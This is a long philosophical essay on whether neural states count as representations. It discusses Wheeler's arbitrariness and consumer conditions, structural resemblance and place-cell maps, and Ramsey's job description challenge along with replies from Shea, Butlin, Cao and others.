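Gallagher and Wheeler debated how much ordinary action involves representations. In *Are minimal representations still representations?* (2008), Gallagher argues that continuous reciprocal causation explains action better than even minimal representations do. According to Wheeler's reply, published the same year, Gallagher lists six properties that, in some combination, make something a genuine representation: being wholly internal; being a discrete, identifiable and enduring thing; being passive; being decoupleable; being strongly instructional, meaning that it fully specifies the resulting behaviour; and being homuncular. Gallagher thinks that defenders of minimal representations have given up all six, and that what remains is not a representation.

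Wheeler agrees that action-oriented representations are neither passive nor strongly instructional. This does little to weaken his position, because he had already rejected the demand for full specification, and Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, notes that theorists often take representations to be causally active. Wheeler leaves decoupleability aside, saying only that he is convinced it is not necessary.

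He says minimal representations also have the other three properties, with some qualifications. Nearly all are inside the brain, though he allows exceptions such as road signs. They can be discrete, and some endure. The fly robot replaces its snap map after every movement, but the robot Toto stores its records of walls for later use. They must also be homuncular, because he thinks all representations are.

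Gallagher had objected that the idea of homuncularity is unclear. He seems to assume that communicating subsystems must work *off-line*, detached from current perception and action, as when someone plans a squash match while sitting on a bus. If so, any homuncular representation would also have to be decoupleable. Wheeler answers with the fly robot, whose subsystems pass information to one another while it moves and depend on that movement for their input. His reply is convincing because the definitions of producer and consumer do not require either to be out of contact with the world.

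Gallagher and Wheeler disagree mainly about how common continuous reciprocal causation is. Both accept that it may underlie action, and that there are no minimal representations where it does. Gallagher thinks it underlies all real-time action, but Wheeler sees no compelling reason to believe this. Wheeler also doubts that such causation alone could explain how an agent responds to what is relevant in its situation.

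Wheeler instead proposes a division of labour. Within one kind of situation, an animal relies on special-purpose mechanisms like those of the cricket and the fly robot, which may or may not contain representations. Continuous reciprocal causation explains how the animal switches between situations, including new ones. The same network could play both roles at different times. Husbands told Wheeler that some GasNets seemed, on a preliminary analysis, to alternate between modular and non-modular phases as the gas spread.

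Dreyfus objected that this still gives representations too large a role, because people's familiarity with the world guides everything they do without representing it. Wheeler conceded that continuous reciprocal causation is more basic than action-oriented representation, but not that it explains everything. He had called his own view an "empirical bet" in 2001, and it was still one in 2008, because neither his concession nor his disagreement with Gallagher rested on measurements of how nervous systems work.

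Some later writers reject the choice between representational and dynamical explanation. Kirchhoff wants to reconstruct representational explanation within a dynamical account of the agent and its environment. He also wants to keep autonomous behaviour distinct from mere reaction, but this doesn't solve Wheeler's problem. If a system has no stable parts, it still lacks a producer and a consumer, even if we need the distinction.

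Summarising his 2017 book *Enactivist Interventions*, Gallagher still holds that action-oriented representations do not fit the standard definitions. *Intentions and Representations* (Gallagher 2024) returns to the question of whether representations can explain an intention to act. His 2015 paper contains the objection that bears most directly on Wheeler's conditions. The shape of a person's grasp reflects the shape of what she is reaching for, so an observer can learn about the object from her hand. But Gallagher argues that this is information only for the observer and "doesn't play the role of information for the system itself".

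That may be true of the hand, but it is hard to say the same of the snap map. The robot's next heading depends on the directions recorded there, whether or not anyone is watching. Gallagher could reply that equations for the robot and its surroundings would predict its path without mentioning information. Those equations would also have to predict what happens if the motion detectors fail while the system that finds the light still works. The robot should then head straight for the light and hit any obstacle in its way. To predict this, the equations would need separate terms for the obstacles and the light, and another for how the robot combines them. This is much the same division into subsystems that Wheeler proposed.

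## Vehicles that resemble what they represent, 2004 to 2026

The builders of the fly robot could have recorded the directions of obstacles as voltages or as numbers, as long as the next stage could read them. A paper map seems to allow less freedom. Lyon is closer to Geneva than to Paris, so its dot must be closer to Geneva's dot than to Paris's, or a traveller who measures with a ruler will go wrong. The map's layout appears to matter to what it represents, yet maps are among the clearest examples of representations. Many philosophers think that the brain contains maps and models too. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga quotes Piccinini's 2018 remark that there is "an emerging consensus" in favour of this approach. If the consensus is right, Wheeler's arbitrariness condition may be wrong about some of the best candidates for neural representation.

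### Two kinds of resemblance

Two things have *first-order resemblance* when they share a property, as a tomato and a London bus are both red. This kind of resemblance cannot explain much about neural representation, since no part of the brain turns red when someone looks at a tomato. Two groups have *second-order resemblance* when the relations among the members of one match the relations among the members of the other, even if the members themselves have nothing in common. The bars of a chart resemble countries in this way when taller bars stand for more populous countries.

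Suppose a rat knows four places, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a rectangle 30 cm by 40 cm. Its brain has a state for each place, and when one becomes active, it tends to activate the others after a delay.

| Places | Distance | Neural states | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | 30 cm | a and b, c and d | 3 ms |
| B and C, A and D | 40 cm | b and c, a and d | 4 ms |
| A and C, B and D | 50 cm | a and c, b and d | 5 ms |

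Each millisecond of delay corresponds to 10 cm of floor, although the states themselves may lie anywhere in the brain. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a general definition. There is a *structural correspondence* if a function f assigns a thing in the world to each vehicle so that, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Here V is a relation between vehicles, H is a relation between things in the world, and ↔ means that one holds exactly when the other does. In the example, f assigns A to a, B to b and so on. V could be "activates after 3 ms", and H would then be "is 30 cm from".

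In a *structural representation*, a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things those vehicles represent. Shea does not count every use of a relation between signals as structural representation. For example, a person's eyes turn further inwards to look at a near object than at a distant one, so the brain could work out an object's distance by comparing a signal for the angle of the left eye with a signal for the angle of the right. The two signals represent the directions of the eyes, but the comparison represents the object's distance, which is not a relation between those directions.

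Resemblance alone is not enough for representation. Morgan (2013) recounts Nelson Goodman's objections in *Representations gone mental*. Goodman objected that everything resembles itself, whereas few things represent themselves. He also objected that resemblance runs both ways. If the rat's brain resembles the floor of the arena, the floor also resembles the brain, but it does not represent the brain. Resemblance also doesn't settle what the states represent. There are 24 ways to pair the four states with the four places, and four of them preserve every distance, because flipping a rectangle over or turning it through 180° leaves the distances between its corners unchanged. The same delays also match four towns at the corners of a rectangle 300 km by 400 km. The problem is worse if any list of pairs counts as a relation. Shea points out that some relation among the states would then match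 the order of rank in a troop of macaques, whichever state was assigned to each monkey.

### How content could make a difference

In 2004 Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argued that second-order resemblance grounds the content of mental representations. Their definition, which Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder quote in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, requires the relations among the vehicles to be physical. This rules out relations that exist only as lists of pairs.

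In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien (2015) treats representation as involving a vehicle, an object and an interpretation, so resemblance between the vehicle and the object is not enough. A paper map gets its interpretation from the thoughts it prompts in a reader, but a vehicle in the brain can get one by changing how the animal is disposed to behave towards the object. This answers Goodman's objection, because the floor does not change how the rat behaves towards its own neurons. It also excludes the distant towns, since the rat's behaviour concerns the arena.

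O'Brien holds that once behaviour has connected the vehicles to a domain, resemblance determines what each vehicle represents. In a rectangular arena, resemblance alone cannot do this, because four pairings of states with places fit equally well. Something else has to connect state a with place A in particular, such as the state becoming active there.

The view is attractive mainly because it might explain how content can affect behaviour. O'Brien describes a conflict between three widely held beliefs: that people act as they do because of what their thoughts represent, that the brain causes behaviour through its intrinsic properties, such as those of its cells and connections, and that these properties do not determine what a thought represents. The beavers that came together by chance illustrate the problem. Their tail slaps mean nothing on Millikan's theory but work as well as any others,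 so the content seems to make no difference to what a slap does.

If content depends on resemblance, one can deny that the brain's intrinsic properties leave content undetermined. The delays in the table belong to the brain and help determine what its states represent. They could also affect where the rat goes, so a single change in the brain could alter both content and behaviour. For example, if the delay between a and c rose from 5 to 8 ms, the route from A to C through B would seem shorter, because its delays total only 3 + 4 = 7 ms, and the rat would walk 70 cm instead of 50.

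This solves only part of the problem, because resemblance depends on the world as well as the brain. If someone lengthened the arena overnight, the delays would stay the same and the rat would set off in the same direction, but the delays would no longer match the distances. So the delays explain which way the rat goes, and their match with the arena explains why it gets there efficiently. Some defenders of structural representation claim no more than this. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that structural correspondences are causally relevant to an animal's success, which Artiga finds plausible.

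### Place cells as a map

The favourite biological example comes from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971 that some neurons there, now called *place cells*, fire mainly when a rat is in one part of its surroundings. Shea reproduces recordings of 32 place cells in a square arena, where each cell has its own preferred area, such as the top right corner or a patch halfway down the left side. Together, the cells indicate the rat's location very accurately. But this does not yet make them a map, because 32 separate detectors could indicate location just as well without any relation between the cells representing anything.

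Distance between places corresponds to *co-activation* between place cells, since cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. The connections behind this could form as the rat explores, because it passes through nearby places one after another. Distance does not correspond to the cells' positions in the tissue. Apart from some small clusters, two neighbouring place cells are no more likely than any other two to have neighbouring preferred areas.

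While the rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences not driven by its current location. Some sequences, called *replay*, match routes the rat has already taken. Others, called *preplay*, match routes it is about to take, often towards a place where it has found food before or can see food now.

Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the brain runs through several sequences of place cells that lead to the food and picks the one that takes the least time. In most models, activity instead spreads outwards from the cell for the rewarded place through the whole array of place cells at once. In both cases the brain uses co-activation as a proxy for distance. Recordings of preplay fit this idea, but they could look much the same if another part of the brain chose the route and the place cells merely reflected that choice, which is one reason to stimulate the cells directly.

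If Shea's supposition is right, the rat *exploits* the correspondence between co-activation and distance. On his account, a system can exploit a correspondence if its processing responds systematically to the relation between the vehicles and the matching relation in the world matters to its tasks. Processing in the hippocampus responds to co-activation, but not to the colour of the cells or their position within a layer. Distance matters to a rat that has learnt to return for food. The system exploits the correspondence if the correspondence directly explains how it performs such tasks. The word "directly" excludes a correspondence with, say, differences in brightness across the arena. Even if co-activation matched these differences more closely than it matched distances, brightness could explain the rat's success only through its connection with distance.

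Some correspondences fail these tests. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could order the calls by how far above the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys do not respond to any such relation between them, so the order represents nothing. A honeybee's dance varies systematically with the direction of nectar, but the bees that follow one dance do not use its relation to other dances.

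In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. This layout resembles a paper map more closely than anything in the hippocampus does. Artiga mentions the hypothesis that it merely saves energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If that is its only benefit, moving some cells without changing what they respond to or affect would leave vision as good as before. The layout would then not be a structural representation, however much it resembled the visual field.

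Shea's account also challenges Wheeler's requirement of covariation, which hardly anyone disputes. Shea thinks that a new place cell that no location makes fire could still get a content from its links to other place cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map picks out a place by its distance from the labelled ones. He also imagines a neural rhythm that happens to have ten stages, which an animal comes to use to calculate the times between ten stages in a plant's life. The rhythm would have been the same whatever the plant did, so it carries no probabilistic information about the plant.

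Wheeler could reply that the new cell's links still vary with the layout of the arena, but he has no similar reply about the rhythm. He would have to either deny that the rhythm represents the plant's life or give up the claim that every representation covaries with its object. Because Shea presents the rhythm as a possibility, not a discovery, it is a stronger objection to the general definition than to any existing claim about the brain.

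### Does resemblance defeat arbitrariness?

Wheeler calls an element arbitrary if anything that can carry certain information could do its job, regardless of non-informational physical properties. If we treat the whole pattern of delays in the rat's brain as one vehicle whose job is to select short routes, the delays have to be roughly in the ratio 3:4:5, because the distances are. What the pattern represents therefore restricts how it can be organised, so the pattern seems not to be arbitrary. Williams and Colling, whom Lee and Calder quote, see neuroscience as moving away from "arbitrary symbols" and towards icons that share the structure of their targets. If Wheeler means the same thing by "arbitrary", arbitrariness is not necessary for representation.

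The drawback of this reading is that Wheeler's condition can no longer explain why other useful matches are not representations. The cuts on a key match the pins in a lock, and this match explains why the key turns, but most people would not say that the key represents the lock. Wheeler can explain why not by pointing out that a drawing of the key, which carries the same information, would not open the door. Someone who has dropped the arbitrariness condition needs a different explanation.

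Wheeler's condition does better when applied to a single state. State a is no better suited to stand for place A than for place C. If a surgeon swapped the cells for a and c and gave each the other's connections, the rat would find its way as well as before. The delays could also be replaced by connection strengths in the same ratios, if the process that selects the route measured those instead.

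Even the pattern may be replaceable. A traveller who can read numbers could use a table of distances instead of a map. A table for n places needs one entry for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 entries, so 32 places need 496. A brain could in principle have 496 cells, each indicating one distance by its firing rate, and with the right wiring it could choose the same routes as a brain with a map. The rat's map is therefore replaceable in a way that a road sign is and a doorstop is not.

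But this defence has a drawback too, because it relies heavily on the phrase "organized and exploited in the right way", and replacing the map with a table would mean replacing most of the system that reads it. One way to keep everything from counting as arbitrary under that phrase was to allow changes to a mechanism's existing links but not the addition of new ones. The brain could then exchange one cell for another, but probably not the whole map for a table.

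The defence also leaves out what many philosophers find important about maps. Shea holds that a system can exploit a structural correspondence only if the relation between the vehicles exists independently of how later processing reacts to them. Co-activation is such a relation. He criticises the psychologist Randy Gallistel for allowing the relation to come from an "interpretive code" alone, since a look-up table would then qualify. On Shea's view, the brain with 496 cells might represent every distance correctly without having a structural representation of the arena.

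The reading that preserves arbitrariness is closer to Wheeler's wording. The ratio of the delays matters because it carries information about distance, and Wheeler excludes only limits that come from *non-informational* properties. Similarly, "meow" can resemble a cat's cry and still be arbitrary in his sense. Defenders of neural maps who deny that representations are arbitrary seem to mean that the structure of a representation depends on the structure of its object, which Wheeler can accept.

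A toy car that Robert Cummins described in 1996 is a more serious counterexample. As the car moves forward, cogs on its rear axle pull a card with a winding slot past a pin. The slot moves the pin from side to side, which steers the wheels, so the car will get through a maze if the bends in the slot match the bends in the track. Shea counts the car as exploiting a structural correspondence if it has a few additions, such as a mechanism that sets the pin to match the car's starting position. But the slot steers the car only because its edges push the pin. A line printed on the card would carry the same information but would not turn the wheels. The card therefore seems to fail the arbitrariness condition for the same reason as the arms of Watt's governor, even though it works rather like a map.

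Wheeler could reply that the card is just a cam, like the shaped discs that guide the needle in some sewing machines, and that a cam does not represent the pattern it produces. Shea could answer that explaining why the car gets through this maze and not another requires mentioning the match between slot and track. But explaining why the key opens one lock and not another also requires mentioning a match, so this answer is not decisive. Place cells avoid the problem because the delays between them do not push the rat anywhere, so a neuroscientist can call them a map without deciding whether the car's card is a representation.

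It is less obvious that place cells meet Wheeler's other condition. Shea notes that there is "no straightforward consumer" for a single place cell's offline activity, because that activity has to interact with the activity of many other cells. Wheeler could treat a whole sequence as the vehicle and the process that compares sequences as its consumer. This works if the comparison happens outside the array of place cells. If activity instead spreads through the array until the cells settle on a route, the same cells store and use the distances, so it is hard to distinguish the producer from the consumer.

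### Is a map more than a detector?

Structural representation appeals to many philosophers because it could answer William Ramsey, who thinks that mere detectors, such as the frog's fibre, do not represent but accepts that inner models do. The answer fails if models and detectors are the same thing, and Morgan argues that anything that meets the conditions for one also meets the conditions for the other.

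A thermostat shows how this could be so. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. The order of the strip's possible curvatures matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat uses this match to control the heating. So the strip is a detector that resembles what it detects, in the second-order sense. Morgan thinks that people distinguish detectors from structural representations only because they confuse structural representations with the mental models used in memory and imagination. He also finds structural representations in plants, and concludes that even if they are genuine representations, there is nothing especially mental about them. Wheeler would not welcome this conclusion, because he denied that a plant represents the sun when it turns before dawn to face the sunrise.

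*Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (Facchin, 2021) tests what Facchin considers the most demanding account available, Gładziejewski's. That account requires a structural correspondence that guides the system's action, that the system can use when the target is absent, and whose errors the system can detect. Facchin argues that some detectors meet all these requirements. He thinks detectors only pass on causal influence, so he concludes that the requirements do not pick out representations.

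He uses the firing pin of a gun as a comparison. When the pin touches the cartridge, it is more likely that someone has pulled the trigger, and designers put the pin there because of that link. But nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger.

Simple detectors can fairly be compared to a firing pin, but a firing pin cannot detect its own errors and is not used to plan shots. A detector that met all of Gładziejewski's requirements would do more than a firing pin, and the extra abilities might be what makes something a representation. One could therefore accept that some detectors meet the requirements and conclude that those detectors are representations.

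Lee and Calder (2023) defend the same requirements and classify doubts like Facchin's as objections about function. People call hearts and parts of the ocean's carbon cycle pumps because they move fluids by mechanical action, as manufactured pumps do. Likewise, Lee and Calder argue, a part of the brain is a representation if it works as a map does. The correspondence only has to be good enough for the task, and when a poor match leads a rat astray, the rat's brain can adjust the map.

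Unlike a pump, which moves water whether or not anyone understands it, a paper map does nothing until someone reads it, so the analogy works only if some part of the rat's brain does the job of a reader without understanding the map. Correcting the map after a mistake is some evidence of this, because it shows that the brain treats the map as something that should match the arena, whereas nothing in a gun treats the firing pin that way.

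### Five ways to define a structural representation

Artiga suspects that the two sides have been talking about different things. On the loosest definition, a correspondence only has to explain how a system successfully uses each vehicle. Some crickets flee when they hear the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose a cell in the cricket's ear fires 50 times as fast with ultrasound as without it. The relation between the two firing rates matches a relation between the frequencies of the two kinds of sound, and the cricket relies on each state occurring at the right time. The cell is then a structural representation, as Morgan would expect.

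A stricter definition requires the animal to use the relation itself. Artiga imagines a drug that makes the cell fire 100 times as fast instead of 50 times, but still only when there is ultrasound. The cricket would escape just as often, so the relation between the firing rates does not matter to it. The same reasoning applies to a light-sensitive cell with many firing rates. A list of each rate, its effects and the light level that produces it would explain how the cell works without comparing the rates. This is a good reply to Morgan's argument, at least for simple detectors.

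The stricter definition still includes some very simple mechanisms. A bee that has found nectar in yellow flowers forms a link between its state for yellow and its state for nectar. The link helps because the connection between yellow flowers and nectar lasts. If a child painted all the flowers in a garden pink, bees would learn a link between pink and nectar that became useless when the paint came off. So the relation between the states matters to the bee's success, although the mechanism may be just two connected detectors.

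Artiga considers three further requirements, each of which makes the definition stricter:

- Some component must respond to the relation between the vehicles. On one hypothesis, the brain marks yellowness and roundness as belonging to one object by making the neurons for them fire in step, and other neurons detect the synchrony.
- The system must perform several mathematical operations on the vehicles, as an insect may do when it returns to food by comparing its present view of a landmark with a stored one.
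- The system must be able to use the vehicles offline. Place cells seem to meet this requirement as well as the others.

Artiga doubts that structural correspondence is what makes the strictest cases good examples of representation. Simple detectors also depend on a correspondence, in the loose sense, and many philosophers deny that they represent. Offline use is different. A rat planning a route has to deal with places where it is not, and there are independent reasons to think that dealing with absent things requires representations. Perhaps the rat's map represents mainly because the rat can use it offline, rather than because it resembles what it maps.

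This is an inference to the best explanation, and Artiga admits that it could be wrong. When place cells fire offline, their sequences help in choosing a route only if the timing matches the distances, so random sequences would be no help. Resemblance could therefore be part of what makes the map a representation without being enough by itself, just as oxygen is part of why fires burn but is also present in rooms without fires. Artiga also notes that some theories would require a component that responds to the relation, because they hold that every representation needs a consumer. If those theories are right, a theory based on resemblance relies on something like Wheeler's condition about internal consumers rather than replacing it.

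Artiga's other challenge, which is harder to answer, is that a useful scientific concept should pick out features that tend to occur together, and the features in the strictest definition may not. For example, a biological clock can keep time for days without any light, so a mere detector of the time of day can work offline. Artiga compares the word "innate", which Paul Griffiths criticised for combining several ideas that don't always apply together in practice. If the features of the rat's map also occur separately, the strictest definition describes the map well but may not identify a general kind of neural state. Only a survey of many nervous systems could show how often the features occur together, and the debate so far has relied on a handful of examples.

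## How much the consumer must do: proposals since 2007

Neural maps interest philosophers partly because of what William Ramsey called the *job description challenge* in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He argued that a scientist who calls an inner state a representation must explain how the state functions as one, and not only as a link between a cause and an effect. Any theory that requires only a consumer has trouble meeting this challenge, because almost every cause acts on something further along.

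### Pumps, sponges and firing pins

In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) quotes an analogy that explains the challenge. Suppose a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump but can say only that it absorbs a chemical. She has described a sponge, so the word "pump" is false as well as unhelpful. Similarly, to count as a representation, a neural state has to do something recognisably like what maps, gauges and signs do. But these depend on people to use them, and nobody inside the head can use a neural state that way. In Ramsey's view, driftwood that happens to form a map to a nearby lake represents nothing until someone uses it as a map.

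Ramsey denies that detectors such as the frog's fibre meet the challenge, even if they have the function Dretske required. The firing pin in Facchin's comparison was originally Ramsey's counterexample to Dretske. Ramsey also imagines planting a tree in his yard for its shade. The shadow's length depends on the sun's position, and he planted the tree because of that dependence, but he uses the shadow only as shade.

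A defender might say that a detector is useful because of the information it carries. According to Gładziejewski's *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Ramsey answers that information could matter beyond covariation only to someone who understood the connection, as a person does when inferring fire from smoke. Putting such a person in the head would restart the regress of inner readers.

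Wheeler's arbitrariness condition lies somewhere between the two options in this argument, mere covariation and full understanding. A firing pin has to strike the cartridge hard enough to set it off, and a tree has to block the light, whatever information they carry. The frog's fibre only has to carry information in a form that the midbrain can use. But the condition does not fully answer the challenge. Suppose a gun's trigger sent a coded pulse to a circuit, which then fired the cartridge. The pulse would be arbitrary, because any code would work if the maker had set the circuit to respond to it, and it would have a producer and a consumer. Engineers would call it a signal, but Ramsey could still say that it passes on the effect of the pull just as the pin did.

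### When consumers are too easy to find

In Millikan's theory, a consumer must not only be downstream of a signal but also have the function of behaving differently when the signal is present. A contraction of the biceps therefore represents nothing to the bones of the forearm, because they don't have the function of behaving differently when it occurs. Patrick Butlin argues that this condition is still too liberal. When someone pulls the trigger of a flintlock pistol, a flint strikes steel, producing a spark that makes the powder explode. The spark has a producer and a consumer, but it doesn't represent to the powder that someone has pulled the trigger.

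The spark is no problem for Wheeler, because only something hot enough could light the powder. Butlin's biological example, which he takes from Peter Schulte, is harder. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, releases the hormone vasopressin, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. The level of vasopressin varies with the concentration of the blood. A different molecule could have done the same job if the kidneys had had receptors for it. The hormone also passes from a producer to a consumer, so it seems to meet all three of Wheeler's conditions.

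Butlin denies that vasopressin is a representation, both because it seems odd to call it one and because doing so adds nothing to the physiological explanation. High concentration causes the release of the hormone, which causes the kidneys to retain water. Wheeler could say the same, since he thinks that parts communicate only if we have to treat them as handling information to understand how they work together. But then he needs a way to tell when we have to, and his definition does not provide one.

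### A consumer that can act independently

Schulte, following Kim Sterelny, looks for a further condition on representation in how an animal produces the state. A piping plover that sees a predator performs a display that distracts it. Many different patterns of light can put the plover's visual system into the same state, provided they come from a predator. So the claim that the bird saw a predator explains why it would also have performed the display if the predator had come from another side. A description of the actual light would not explain this. In the simplified version of the kidney example, by contrast, only one kind of stimulus leads to the release of vasopressin.

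Butlin objects that an animal can use a simply produced state in a sophisticated way. For example, when honeybees smell certain flowers inside the hive, they fly to the place where they remember those flowers growing. Only one kind of stimulus, a particular mixture of chemicals at the antennae, produces the bee's inner state. But the bee's response also depends on its memory of where the plants grow, and rewards can change that response. The bee can also fly to the same place without the scent, so explaining how it flies there is separate from explaining how it comes to do so at a suitable time. The inner state helps explain the timing. In the kidney example, the two explanations can't be separated in this way, because the hormone's action is simply how the kidneys come to retain more water.

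This contrast is difficult to turn into a definition. Butlin argues that it isn't enough to require that the consumer be able to respond to the same signal in different ways. His counterexample is the silk tree, which folds its leaves at night when a chemical makes the cells at the base of each leaf change shape. If the tree could also make a substance that blocked the chemical, the leaves would sometimes stay open when the chemical was present, but they would be just as passive as before. Nor is it enough to require that other things be able to cause the same response, since a second hormone with the same effect on the kidneys would meet this requirement without making vasopressin a representation.

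Butlin's own proposal distinguishes the smallest mechanism with the function of responding to the signal from the smallest mechanism that generates the resulting behaviour. He thinks a state with a producer and a consumer is a representation if neither mechanism is part of the other. For example, some ants rush towards the source of a chemical alarm. The mechanism that detects the alarm is separate from the one that moves the ant, which also does so on many other occasions, so the alarm counts as a representation. In the silk tree, the channels that respond to the chemical are part of the joint that moves the leaf, so the chemical doesn't count as a representation.

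Under this proposal, the frog's signal is probably a representation, since frogs turn and leap for many reasons. The neurons that steer a female cricket towards a male probably qualify too, because a cricket can turn without hearing a song. Wheeler had said the mechanism in the robot cricket was surely not representational.

A chain of hormones suggests that separate mechanisms are not enough for representation. Under stress, the hypothalamus releases a hormone that makes the pituitary gland release a second hormone, which makes the adrenal glands produce cortisol. The pituitary and the adrenal glands are separate mechanisms, since neither is part of the other. If producing cortisol counts as behaviour, the first hormone meets Butlin's condition, although the chain is much like the kidney example with an extra step.

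Butlin could reply that only the behaviour of a whole animal counts, and his discussion of the brain suggests this view. His example is the human orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes whose activity seems to represent how rewarding various outcomes would be. If the behaviour this activity causes is the next step in a calculation, it is doubtful that one mechanism responds to the activity and another generates that step. If the behaviour is what the person finally does, there are the two mechanisms Butlin needs, because prefrontal areas select the action and the motor system carries it out. He accepts that the value of his condition for neuroscience depends on whether the second description generally explains more than the first.

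*Understanding the "active" in "enactive"* raises a general problem for theories that explain representation in terms of action. If an action is by definition something that an agent's representations guide, the explanation is circular. Butlin's definition avoids this circularity because it mentions only mechanisms and their functions, but for the same reason a chain of glands can satisfy it.

### Action guidance and a map

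Gładziejewski makes a similar complaint about theories on which a state is a representation because it guides action. On Mark Bickhard's version, an inner state that prepares an animal for an action presupposes the conditions in which the action would succeed, and these conditions are its content. A bacterium, for instance, benefits from continuing to swim only while the sugar around it is increasing. Bickhard thinks this explains how an animal can discover its own errors. The animal cannot compare an inner state directly with the world, and a second state that checked the first would itself need checking, but the animal can register that an action has failed.

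Gładziejewski replies that a failed action reveals a false representation only if a representation guided the action, and Bickhard has to show that one did. He argues that once a biologist has said when swimming succeeds, saying that an inner state represents those conditions adds nothing. His counterexample is a simulation published in 2003 by Randall Beer, who evolved an agent that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. As a shape fell, the agent's network wavered between catching and avoiding until it settled on one. Bickhard's theory would count this wavering activity as a representation, although Beer found nothing inside the agent that detected or modeled circles or diamonds.

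Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg use the frog to defend another theory of this type. They argue that the frog's brain does more than relay a cause, because its response can fail to match the stimulus. If an experimenter removes one side of the optic tectum, the midbrain area where the frog's optic fibres end, the fibres from the eye eventually grow into the other side. The frog then snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski objects that one can cross the connections of a light switch or a tap in much the same way. He thinks the frog has a reflex that is set off by small dark moving things and usually brings it food.

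To show that guiding action is not enough to make something a representation, Gładziejewski describes three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local resident, one follows a trail of red balls someone laid along the route, and one uses a map. Something guides each of them, but he thinks only the third relies directly on a representation. Her success depends on whether the map's layout matches that of the streets. He concludes that a representation must guide action through a structural match with what it represents.

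The trail of balls is a better counterexample to this conclusion than he allows. The balls lie along the route, so the line they make has the same shape as the route, and the walker would get lost if it didn't. But she cannot study the trail at home the night before. The stricter account that Facchin tested, which is also Gładziejewski's, does require that a system be able to use the structure when its target is absent. This ability may matter more than the structural match, as Artiga suspected in the case of the rat.

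The rewired frog is also a difficulty for his view. It misses because positions on its tectum no longer correspond correctly to directions in the world, so a normal frog's success seems to depend on a structural match. He could reply that the frog uses each position on the tectum separately, whereas the rat's brain seems to rely on relations between positions when it compares routes.

### Functions without a dedicated consumer

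Shea agrees that content depends on relations that help a system to succeed, but he accepts covariation as well as structural correspondence. He also denies that content depends on a particular consumer. In his theory, the system as a whole has *task functions*, which are outcomes that it can bring about in a range of circumstances and that some process has stabilised because of their benefits. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to keeping the individual alive. A state represents whatever it is related to in the way that most directly explains how the system achieves such an outcome.

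The theory applies naturally to the frog, whose signal covaries both with flies and with small dark moving things. Small dark moving things help to explain how the frog feeds itself only because most of them are edible, so the covariation with flies seems to be the more direct explanation. The theory is also less strict about the beavers that came together by chance. Their first tail slap would mean nothing, but slaps could acquire content once they had helped to keep the beavers alive, even though the beavers had no ancestors.

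Shea's theory does not use a consumer to distinguish signals from other useful causes, so it risks counting vasopressin as a representation. His main safeguard is to expect a representational explanation to describe an algorithm in which states with different contents occur at different stages. A hormone that simply links one organ to another has too little processing around it for such an explanation to be much use. Whether a state counts as a representation then depends on how complicated the system is, and there is no obvious place to draw a line.

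Karen Neander, by contrast, gives the main role to the producer. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she holds that when a sensory system has the function of producing a state in response to something, the state represents that thing. Toads, for example, snap at a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but tend to ignore the same strip when it moves broadside on. Certain cells in the toad's tectum show a similar preference. Neander infers that their activity represents a small, elongated thing moving lengthwise, and not food. She reasons that a system can have the function of responding only to what can affect it, and a worm's food value does not affect a toad's eyes.

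On Neander's theory, a toad that snaps at cardboard is not misperceiving anything, although it gets no meal. That seems right as an account of how the toad's vision works, but less so as an account of why snapping is worthwhile. The theory mainly concerns what a sensory representation represents, and it does not say what makes a state a representation. A producer with the right sort of function is not enough to meet Ramsey's challenge, because the hypothalamus has the function of releasing vasopressin in response to concentrated blood, and that alone does not make its state a representation.

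### Where are the users?

Rosa Cao asked in 2012 which parts of a brain could be consumers. She proposed that a signal has content only if its receiver can use it to gain something from its environment and has some flexibility in how it responds. She requires only modest flexibility. Butlin notes that even the kidneys have some, because a different molecule could have evolved to do what vasopressin does. Cao's requirement is therefore close to Wheeler's arbitrariness condition.

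Cao concludes that signals between single neurons have at best a very weak kind of meaning, however closely they covary with events outside the body, though neuroscientists often describe single neurons as senders and receivers of messages. A neuron in the frog's midbrain cannot catch a fly. It can do little except fire or stay silent when other cells act on it. The receiver of a signal about flies is the whole frog, to which any group of neurons contributes only a little.

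If Cao is right, Wheeler has a problem, because his consumers are subsystems and nothing would pass from one part of the frog to another as a message about flies. Wheeler could reply that a consumer doesn't have to gain anything for itself. He treats ribosomes as consumers of messenger RNA because of what building proteins contributes to the cell, even though the ribosomes gain nothing from it. Similarly, the circuit that turns the frog could be a consumer because of what turning contributes to the frog.

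Theorists might posit a consumer only to get the content they want. Godfrey-Smith raised this doubt about genes in 2007. Some philosophers treat the whole process that turns a fertilised egg into an adult as the consumer of a genetic message. He asked whether there was "any independent motivation" to believe in such consumers, apart from the wish to say more about the message's content.

Shea (2013), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, replies by comparing two ways an organism can come to suit its environment. Some water fleas grow protective spines when they detect chemicals from predators. Suppose that another population has lived among predators for so long that it grows spines without the cue. The first population relies on information from the environment, and Shea would say that the second relies on information from its genes, which selection has matched to the presence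 of predators. He argues that if development reads the chemical cue, it also reads the genes. He adds that in some real cases selection seems to have favoured individuals that relied more on one source than the other, which is hard to describe without treating both as sources of information.

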